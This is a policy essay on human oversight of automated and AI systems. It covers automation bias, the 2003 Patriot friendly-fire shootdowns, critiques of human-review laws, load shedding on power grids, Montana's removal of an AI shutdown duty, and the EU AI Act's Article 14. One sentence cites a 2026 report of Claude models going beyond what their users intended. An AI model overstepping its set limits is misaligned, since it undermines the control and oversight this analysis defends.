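In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on a military task. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09. About 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan, had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. In five practice rounds, with feedback after each answer and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, hardly better than guessing.

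Participants then completed ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to identify an aircraft that had some or all of its features hidden. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion from a team member, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some participants read that the team member had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still in testing. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

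Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. If the suggestions were right half the time, they contradicted the participant's first answer in about half of those rounds. In that case, participants gave way in nearly half of all disagreements, unless they often abandoned answers that the suggestion supported.

Trust varied with experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated how likely people were to change their answer after an AI's suggestion:

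| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (had heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The proposed explanation is that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate how well they understand it, and people who know a lot also know its limits. But the right-hand column is based on few people, because the quiz was so hard that only 25 participants got full marks.

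Some changed answers were improvements, since the AI was sometimes right. Among people who had done badly in practice, about 50 percent of changes were improvements for those with the least AI background, and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them more cautious.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because junior personnel do this kind of identification. A trained crew would surely score better than 2.65 out of five. But training can also teach people to defer to the machine, as it had with US Patriot crews by 2003.

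### Two friendly aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them.

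The crew had one more check, a coded signal that a military aircraft's transponder answers to show that the aircraft is friendly. The Patriot sent the signal and got no answer because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the Tornado's crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

A missing reply was one of the computer's criteria for classifying an object as hostile. The silence seemed to confirm the classification, but the crew were checking it against evidence the computer had already used.

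The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They had about one minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado. The ministry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the object as its path changed.

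Commanders responded by adding a human step, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. Crews left the computers in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless someone stops it, but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until a person returned it to ready, which was meant to give commanders a chance to review the decision.

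On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes the operators as "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

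There was no missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found one of the jets instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

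US Central Command's summary instead describes the order as a command to launch two missiles. Both accounts may refer to the same order, since readying the launchers had the effect of a command to fire. If Hawley is right about what the director intended, the new safeguard worked as designed, because nothing fired until a person acted, but that person did not know or had forgotten what the action would do.

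By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. This did not surprise Hawley, who had warned the army in 1992 about its use of automatic mode. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over at once when it fails. A US general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Yet after the 1991 Gulf War the army had given its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

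The army was already required to keep such systems under "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in Hawley's experience it had little effect on how engineers designed Patriot or how crews used it. Officials could say they met the requirement if there was "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

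### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people in automated systems can absorb the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

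The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In a moral crumple zone, someone gets the blame unfairly, while the people who wrote the classification criteria or shortened the training escape it.

The 2003 cases fit this idea only in part. In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, but Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious example of hindsight, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. In the Tornado case, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence. The British inquiry looked well beyond the operator and listed the classification criteria, the firing doctrine, the missing equipment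 and the planning of air routes among the causes.

They might have found that harder if a statute had assigned the decision to the officer on duty. The officer would then be legally responsible for every mistaken shot, however little the screen showed. A legislature that reserves a decision to humans can reduce this risk by also holding other people responsible for their parts in it, such as the official who certified the classifier and the commander who declared the crew ready.

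### When a safeguard makes a weak system acceptable

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine. Another 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

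Green first objects that the evidence does not support these policies. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody approve each one without reading it. Giving people real discretion does not solve the problem either, because they can add mistakes of their own by trusting an algorithm too much or too little. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. US judges, by contrast, often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

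The second objection, which matters more to legislators, is Green's argument that promising human oversight makes people willing to accept algorithms they would otherwise reject. Two US state supreme courts allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could still decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect, said the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff used their own discretion. Courts and agencies answer criticism of the software by pointing to human oversight, often before anyone has tested whether that oversight works.

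A partly effective safeguard can do harm. In a hypothetical case, software recommends 100 strikes, ten of them on the wrong targets. No legislature would let it fire by itself with that record. Legislators approve it on condition that an officer confirms each strike, because they expect officers to catch nine of the ten mistakes. The officers catch only three, so seven wrong strikes go ahead. None of these would have happened if the legislators had not trusted the officers to catch mistakes and had rejected the software.

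Green's evidence comes mainly from courts, police forces and welfare offices, so the size of the effect in a missile battery could be quite different. Soldiers may practise a single task more intensively than judges practise reading risk scores, but they have far less time to decide.

Green would keep human review but require an agency to show that it works before relying on it. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would have to review and approve this case through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. For a secret weapon, a committee with security clearance would have to stand in for the public. The army put Patriot's launchers on standby without first showing that its human check worked.

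### What real control takes

The policies that Green reviewed roughly agree that, for oversight to be meaningful, the person must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider everything relevant instead of relying on it. The Patriot cases show that the person also needs enough time. The person must also be able to refuse without suffering for it, because otherwise the authority to refuse is worth little.

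| Condition | The crew that shot down the Tornado | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute, with training to fire early | An instruction to wait until the last safe moment |
| Information | A missile symbol, no transponder reply and no wider picture | A direct link to headquarters |
| Competence | Full training, but on generic threats | Practice with false alarms and with the missiles Iraq actually had |
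| Authority to refuse | Rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence | A clear duty to hold fire when the evidence is thin |
| No penalty for refusing | A risk of being killed if the missile was real | The same treatment for an honest refusal as for an honest shot |

Formally, this crew was in full control, because a person made the decision within the rules and after a check. But the crew clearly lacked enough information and the right kind of practice, and more authority would not have made up for either. The officer had every right to refuse but saw nothing on the screen that gave a reason to.

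The conditions also compete with each other, since a call to headquarters provides information but uses up time. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each launch. This added a second opinion, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask for one. In Hawley's view, the rule took Patriot out of the war, and the troops it protected were lucky that no more missiles came.

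Penalties are the easiest condition to overlook because they need not be written down. If an officer holds fire on an object that turns out to be a missile, everyone will know who let it through, but if it was an airliner, nobody may ever learn how close it came to being shot down. If a commander tracks how often each crew overrules the software and asks only the crews that do so often to explain themselves, they will soon start agreeing with it. Asking crews to explain some approvals as well would make the pressure more even.

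Limiting an AI system's role also depends on the system keeping to that role. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models went beyond what their users intended, with minimal real-world impact, so a legislature should not assume that a system will stay within the limits set for it.

### Five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a minimum decision time of five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack. Time-critical defences would be exempt, and commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. The group accepts that the delay is "not a guarantee of meaningful oversight", but regards it as a precondition without which training and good displays are useless.

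The figure comes from research on how fast people can take in a situation. In the group's reading, people understand almost nothing in less than three seconds, understand more with each second up to about seven, and gain less after that. Part of the evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A weapon's operator probably needs more time than those drivers, because a driver has to notice where the other cars are in a familiar kind of scene, while the operator has to work out what a blurred object is and whose side it is on.

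A practised operator with five seconds to decide could notice that an object is flying along a published airline route, is much too slow for a missile, or is outside the area the commander set. Any of these would be enough to stop an attack, if the screen showed it clearly. But the operator would not have time to call headquarters, learn that the label on a building is years out of date, tell whether a man with a rifle is guarding sheep, or weigh the lives of a target's neighbours. Someone has to do this work earlier if it is to be done at all.

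The rule probably would not have saved the Tornado. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the crew's time at less than ten seconds, but the Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, twelve times the proposed five-second minimum. Patriot might also have been exempt as a time-critical defence. The F/A-18 case supports the proposal better. If the tactical director's screen had shown that a launcher would fire in five seconds, the director would have learned what the order had set off and could perhaps have cancelled it.

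Congress would have to decide what happens if the operator has not responded when the five seconds run out. If the weapon then fires, the operator is only on the loop, and a distracted operator's silence counts as consent. The group says its rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, which implies that the weapon must wait for approval, and the statute should make this requirement explicit.

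The law should also specify how to count the time when several targets appear together. If 20 drones each propose a target at once and the five-second delays run at the same time, one operator has a quarter of a second for each. The law would need to guarantee five seconds of a person's attention per target, which means either adding operators or reviewing the targets one at a time.

A minimum review time can also become the normal one. Buildings don't move, so a planning staff choosing among them has time for a longer review, but it could approve 12 strikes a minute and still meet the five-second minimum. Congress could avoid this by setting several minimums, with seconds for a moving vehicle and hours for a building on a planned list. Despite its gaps, the proposal is easier to check than a general duty to exercise judgment, because anyone with the weapon's log can see whether five seconds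 passed. Congress could also learn from each waiver where commanders think they cannot spare five seconds.

### What imperfect review is worth

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still want a person in the decision. No safeguard catches everything, so they would compare the number of deaths with review to the number without it. In the example of the 100 strikes, if the military will use the software whatever the legislature decides, officers who catch three of the ten mistakes prevent three wrongful attacks.

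Delay has some value even when the reviewer is no more accurate than the machine. The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited before firing, because the computer would have received better data. Review also limits how many targets a fault can affect. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each recommendation can approve at most 120 an hour, so a fault found after an hour has affected at most 120 targets per officer on duty, while software working alone might have processed thousands.

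Approval also leaves a record. Investigators can ask a named officer what the screen showed, what the order meant and why it seemed right, and the answers may reveal a flaw in the system. The British board used witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, and made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The record can also help an agency blame the officer, so its value depends on who investigates.

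Reviewers do sometimes stop errors, and review seems to work best when the person has information that the machine lacks. Green notes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. They had more time than a missile crew and could look at other information about the family. Petrov had only minutes in 1983, but he too had knowledge that the warning system lacked.

Hawley's account partly supports both sides. After 2003 the army accepted that Patriot is not always right and began teaching crews how to question its classifications. Yet mistakes like those of 2003 occurred in later tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for. Hawley also warns that in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed, and the missiles would get through.

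A legislature can find out how well a given crew reviews the software's recommendations. It could require the armed forces to insert false recommendations into exercises, with the launchers disabled, and report how many the crews reject. Airport security agencies similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The exercises would also have to count the correct recommendations that crews reject, or a crew could get a perfect score by refusing everything. If crews caught 30 of 100 planted errors, their true rate would probably lie between 20 and 40 percent, which is precise enough to show that an expectation of 90 percent was wrong. Legislators could then decide whether to accept the software with the review it actually gets, pay for better training and displays, or give the system a smaller role.

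## Rules for AI in power, water and other infrastructure

Power grids used machines to make dangerous decisions without human approval long before anyone called them AI, and few people object. A failing network can collapse before staff have read the first alarm, so engineers let automatic devices make the most time-critical disconnections. Many grid operators are private companies, and the rules they follow come mostly from licences, technical standards, regulators and contracts.

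### How a grid cuts off its customers

*Load shedding* means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the network running. It can start when the frequency of the alternating current drops too far below its normal level, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators supply the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole network.

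A simple formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

rate of fall = *f* × *d* / 2*H*

Here *f* is the normal frequency and *d* is the shortage as a share of demand. *H* is the network's inertia, roughly the number of seconds for which the energy stored in its spinning machines could meet all demand. With a frequency of 50 hertz, a shortage of 10 percent and an inertia of 5 seconds, the frequency falls by half a hertz per second. It reaches 49 hertz after two seconds and 47.5 hertz after five, the level at which many power stations disconnect. Extra output from other stations slows the fall, but an operator would still have almost no time to respond.

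In continental Europe, the automatic response works like this:

1. Relays, which are small devices in substations, continuously measure the frequency.
2. At 49 hertz, the first group of relays disconnects about 5 percent of demand, each within a fraction of a second.
3. If the frequency keeps falling, further groups disconnect more customers. By 48 hertz, they have cut off almost half of demand.
4. Once supply matches demand again, the frequency recovers, and operators reconnect districts as power becomes available.

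Engineers decide long before these cuts happen which lines will have a relay set to 49 hertz, which will have one set lower and which will have none. Nobody approves the cuts at the time. The settings therefore rank the lines by priority, even if nobody has written the ranking down.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's electricity network lost a large wind farm and a gas power station after a lightning strike. Relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, and the network survived. Most customers had power again within 45 minutes. Newcastle Airport also lost power, because it was on a line that the local company had fitted with a relay. The relays worked as intended, so any mistake was in the choice of which lines to fit with them.

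Slower shortages leave time for people to order the power cuts. Britain's emergency plan divides ordinary customers into 18 lettered blocks and cuts off each block for three hours at a time, with exemptions for sites such as major hospitals. Households can look up their letter in advance. During a shortage, the grid operator would only have to decide when to start and how many blocks to cut, because the sequence would already be set.

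Such lists can contain serious mistakes. In February 2021, Texas utilities cut power on orders from the grid operator during extreme cold. The owners of some gas facilities that supplied power stations had never registered them as critical, so the utilities disconnected them, which made the shortage worse. The utilities also had so many lines they could not cut that they struggled to rotate outages among the rest, and some homes had no power for days. State officials counted 246 deaths from the storm. Having humans in the loop did not correct the list, because the operators followed it.

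Load shedding is still good evidence that people can make a hard value judgment in advance and leave machines to carry it out, but it is weaker evidence that they make it democratically. In the United States, Congress gave a federal commission power over reliability standards, and the commission approves standards written by a non-profit company, NERC. Regional planners design the relay programme, and utilities choose which lines to disconnect. This chain of authority leads back to voters, but most of them have never seen the list of lines that affects them.

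### When software picks the districts

The best argument for a learning system is that fixed lists go out of date. A district with many rooftop solar panels may be sending power into the network on a sunny afternoon, so a relay that cuts it off deepens the shortage. Software with live data could avoid that mistake, and could also check which hospitals have working backup generators and which streets have residents on ventilators. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

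But software that chooses districts also needs a measure of which choice is better. Suppose a city has five districts of equal size and has to cut off one on each of ten evenings. A rota cuts each district twice. Software designed to minimise economic losses might cut the same district all ten times, because its residents earn the least and its few shops close early. Each cut would follow correctly from the software's objective. A public hearing would probably have rejected this pattern, but nobody would have submitted it to one.

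If operators tended to spare the districts that complained most loudly, a system trained on their past decisions could learn to do the same without anyone having written that preference down.

A regulator could address much of this by publishing the objective and some firm constraints. It could, for instance, exempt hospitals and forbid a second cut to any district until every other eligible district has had one. In the example, that constraint would limit each district to two cuts but still let the software choose the best district each evening. The utility could also run the software on data from past shortages and publish who would have lost power, so that people could object to a pattern before it affected them. If the software failed or issued an order that would break a constraint, the relays and the published list would take over.

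Some utilities may be able to avoid part of the choice. Data centres increasingly agree to reduce their power use in return for a faster connection to the grid. Utility Dive cites modelling by Boston University researchers in which AI workloads could vary by 18 to 55 percent of their average power consumption and still meet their service requirements. If data centres used 10 percent of a network's power and could cut 30 percent of that immediately, total demand would fall by 3 percent. That is more than half of the first automatic cut in demand in continental Europe, and the burden would fall on companies that had accepted it. This would work only if the data centres responded within a second or two, and many current agreements assume more notice.

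### Montana's shutdown duty

In early 2025 Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Most of it bars government from restricting the private ownership or use of computing resources unless the restriction is "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this is the strictest test US courts apply to a law. The bill also had a section on AI control of critical infrastructure, which changed a great deal before Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025.

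| | Bill as introduced | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a critical facility, wholly or partly | Only a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |
| Switching the AI off | The operator must be able to disable its control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No duty |
| Running without it | The operator must have a fallback and a redundancy plan, and must test them | No duty |
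| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback, with a review every year | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework; due after the system is deployed |
| Federal plans | Not mentioned | A plan made under federal requirements is enough |

Suppose a private water company lets software control its pumps and chlorine doses. The bill as introduced would have required the company to have staff or older equipment that could keep clean water flowing with the software off, and to test that arrangement. The act instead requires a written policy, which a court might find unreasonable if it said only that the supplier would repair any fault. But the act sets no deadline for writing the policy, assigns no agency to read it and specifies no penalty for failing to write one.

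One of the frameworks the company has to consider comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate an AI system that misbehaves. The company may consider this advice and decide against it. The act also cites an international standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently meaning 42001, and the error remains in the state's code (Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, 2025).

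The narrower definition may matter as much as the removal of the shutdown duty. The Montana Legislature left "consequential decision" undefined and excluded systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or prepare material for someone else's assessment, as well as cybersecurity software and many chatbots. A program that ranks districts for an operator might be excluded as preparatory, even if the operator accepts its ranking every time.

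The legislature also removed language that later regulators could have cited to support requiring a manual fallback. The bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical facilities and return them to human control as a compelling public interest. The act lists only making sure that a facility has a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a city or state regulator could still argue that its reason for requiring a manual fallback was compelling. A later legislature could also change the act.

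It is unclear who wanted the shutdown duty removed. MultiState reports the amendment without naming anyone who asked for it or giving their reasons. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and that the result was unfair to business. But he was talking about AI regulation in general, and he had introduced the shutdown duty himself, so the remark does not explain the change very well. The clause on federal plans suggests that somebody worried about duplicate requirements, and the exclusions suggest a wish to spare routine software, but neither concern would have required dropping the duty altogether.

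Switching off software in a hurry can itself cause a blackout, which was a reasonable objection to the original text. But the bill already required operators to consider such disruptions before a full shutdown, and legislators who found that too weak could have required a gradual handover.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets much stronger duties for the systems it covers. It classifies AI as high-risk when its makers intend it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

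Software that chooses which districts to cut off to save a network from collapse would probably qualify. A demand forecast probably would not, even if the choice of districts later depended on it. An ordinary relay falls outside the Act because it only compares a measurement with a fixed setting. The Act's exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks closely resemble Montana's. But the Act exempts software that detects patterns in past decisions only if it is not meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review. Montana left out that condition.

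Article 14 contains the duty of human oversight. Designers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system in a safe state.

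This is not a reserved decision, because nobody has to approve each action. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so software could cut off districts within a second if an engineer could supervise it and stop it safely. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

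Article 14 requires the ability to stop the AI. Montana's first text also required the ability to carry on without it, which Article 14 does not. Other EU laws require operators of essential services to plan for continuity, but they do not require a utility to practise working without its AI.

The Act also gives the public weaker safeguards for infrastructure AI than for other high-risk AI. Someone refused a loan with the help of a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, but a family whose street loses power has no such right, because the Act exempts infrastructure systems from that provision. Public bodies don't have to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights, as they must for other high-risk AI, and the systems are registered nationally instead of in the EU's public database. Keeping a grid's weak points secret is sensible, but a family could learn why its district was chosen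 for a power cut without seeing a map of substations.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it. An air-defence crew's software is therefore exempt from the human oversight requirements in Article 14, which may apply to a grid operator's software. If a company sells the same system for a civilian network and an army base, the Act still covers the civilian use. The exclusion exists because national governments in the EU keep responsibility for national security, so it does not imply that weapons need less oversight.

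The high-risk duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A private utility that wanted to avoid Article 14 would therefore have a reason to install its software early and change it as little as possible.

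### Finding out what utilities use

A regulator cannot limit the role of software it doesn't know about. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began auditing the use of AI by gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities must provide an inventory of their AI models, disclose their policies, and say whether each model is generative or an older kind of machine learning. The News International reported that the first filings were due within 60 days.

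The commission defines AI broadly enough to include systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so its definition would cover many tools that Montana's leaves out. It plans to judge the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks. Its concerns include invented output, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The known uses are fairly mild. Con Edison uses AI in customer service and to find equipment problems early, and the New York Power Authority uses it to examine drone images of vegetation.

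The audit does not forbid anything. Its value depends on whether the inventory shows what each system is allowed to do. An "outage management" entry could describe a map on an operator's screen or a program that opens switches by itself. The commission could ask utilities to state whether each system informs, recommends, acts under supervision or acts alone, and to report any changes. Filings twice a year would then reveal the kind of drift that led it to open the inquiry.

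In March 2026, the Arizona Corporation Commission opened a proceeding on utilities' use of AI by inviting electricity, gas and larger water companies to take part (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026). An invitation is quicker to arrange than an audit, but the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to be thorough.

Security agencies also advise utilities on AI. Nine agencies from seven countries, among them the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, check whether they need AI for a given job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

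It separates uses by how close they are to the equipment. Predictive models typically work near the machinery, and some modern controllers already run small ones that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Large language models mostly work in business systems, often on data exported from the plant. The distinction is useful to a legislature because people have time to notice an error in a report, whereas a controller's error may open a valve before anyone notices.

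In their guidance, CISA and its partners warn that a model can become less accurate as a plant changes, and that false alarms can distract operators and cause further mistakes. Operators who rely on AI may also miss dangers that the AI misses. But the guidance is voluntary, and it does not specify who should decide whether a particular use is acceptable.

The agencies also note that a company may struggle to produce a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions even where regulations require one. Wilden reported doubt that most utilities could reconstruct what their AI had done, but this is one expert's judgment rather than a survey, so the share of utilities that can't do so could be much smaller. Still, Wilden also reported that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use, which suggests that utilities recognise the problem.

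Engineers can reconstruct a relay's decision from two numbers, the frequency it measured and its setting. For a learning system, the utility would have to save the data the system received, the exact version of the model, its output, any human approval and the command that reached the equipment. This record would show what happened and let engineers run the decision again. It might not explain why the model selected one district, but engineers could change one input at a time and see whether the selection changed. A supplier that updates its model remotely would have to keep the old versions, and a regulator could make this a condition of the model's use.

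Utilities may welcome some of these rules. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that participants in a meeting of utility organisations said adoption will depend on validation, workforce readiness and regulatory confidence, among other things. A company that knows what evidence a regulator will accept can buy a system with less fear of having to remove it.

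### What a manual fallback costs

The best case for a manual fallback comes from Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers took remote control of three regional power companies and opened their switches, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for some time. If they had depended on equipment that only software could operate, the blackout would probably have lasted much longer.

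Many operators elsewhere might not do as well. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The question was about manual work in general, and a utility that loses its AI can often return to older automatic controls, so more than 15 percent could probably manage without AI. But as a utility removes those older controls, it would have to rely more on manual work if its AI failed.

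The figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report by an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition. The report drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The group wants Congress and the administration to make resilience a central aim of AI security policy. Its members have an interest in more security spending, but the threat is real. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported that attackers had recently reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, often through devices with default passwords or none.

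Staff are the largest cost. One control-room position needs about five people to cover every hour of the year, allowing for leave and training. If each costs $150,000 a year, the position costs $750,000. That is 75 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers, but $250 per customer for a water company with 3,000. A law that required the same fallback everywhere would therefore ruin some operators while costing others little. Small water companies could share a trained crew, as long as the law did not let every company in a region rely on the same five people during the same attack.

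Slower operation also costs money. Suppose that people working without the software need an extra 300 megawatts of power stations on standby, at $10 per megawatt-hour. A 24-hour drill would then cost $72,000 in standby power, while refusing to use the software would cost about $26 million a year. Drills also keep staff from losing skills they would otherwise rarely use. During a drill, an operator might make a mistake that the software would not have made. A utility can reduce that risk by holding drills on mild days when it has power to spare, though staff should also practise a winter crisis in a simulator.

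The most serious objection to an off switch is that the grid may depend on the system being switched off. An official might suspect a fault in software that coordinates 2,000 megawatts of batteries across a region, and shut it down during the evening peak. If the batteries stopped too, the network would lose as much power as two large power stations produce. The frequency would fall, and relays might disconnect hundreds of thousands of homes. An attacker could also use the off switch.

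The 2019 British blackout was a small example of this danger. When the frequency dropped, protective software shut down dozens of commuter trains around London. The trains stopped safely, but drivers could restart only some of them. About 30 had to wait for a technician, and passengers were stuck for hours.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that some older equipment has run for decades and that operators cannot replace it, or even isolate it from the rest of the network, without disrupting essential services. He thinks the usual advice is good but 15 or 20 years late, and that the people giving it often don't know what these systems look like. A fallback rule written without engineers could easily be just as uninformed about the equipment.

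A fallback only helps if operators know when to use it. In August 2003, an alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour that they were losing power lines. Investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have prevented the blackout that followed, which affected about 50 million people. The operators had the authority to make that cut but did not know it was needed. A utility that uses AI to monitor its network should therefore have a separate source of basic measurements that keeps working if the AI fails.

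These cases support matching the fallback to the AI system's role. If AI only forecasts demand, the utility can keep its old forecasting method. If AI recommends districts, an up-to-date printed list may be enough. Software that acts by itself should hand control gradually to fixed automatic settings before trained people take over, because people cannot do a relay's job. Montana's first text came fairly close to this, though it would have been better if it had required a gradual handover and put less burden on small companies.

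Private companies have little reason to pay on their own for drills in running their networks without AI. A utility that drops the drills saves money every year, while its customers bear much of the cost of a long blackout. A regulator can correct this by requiring the drills, publishing whether each utility passed, and letting utilities recover the cost through bills. Customers would then see how much they pay to keep their network able to run without AI, and could argue at a public hearing about whether it was worth the price.

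## Whether limits survive competition between states

Keeping trained staff in a utility's control room costs money, but armed forces that keep people in their decisions might lose a war to an enemy that doesn't. On this view, a democracy that limits AI in its own weapons protects nobody, because it gives up speed that its rival keeps. The US government has made a version of this argument against a treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it fears that formal rules would hobble useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed them. Many voters are open to the argument too, since the Gallup survey found majority support for autonomous weapons only when its question mentioned rivals.

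### A game with two states

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to keep human approval for a certain kind of attack or to delegate it to machines. A state that delegates alone gains a military advantage worth 4, and its rival loses 4. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out. Each state that delegates also raises the risk of an accidental war, which adds 1 to both states' expected losses. The numbers are only illustrative.

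| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B 3 |
| A delegates | A 3, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

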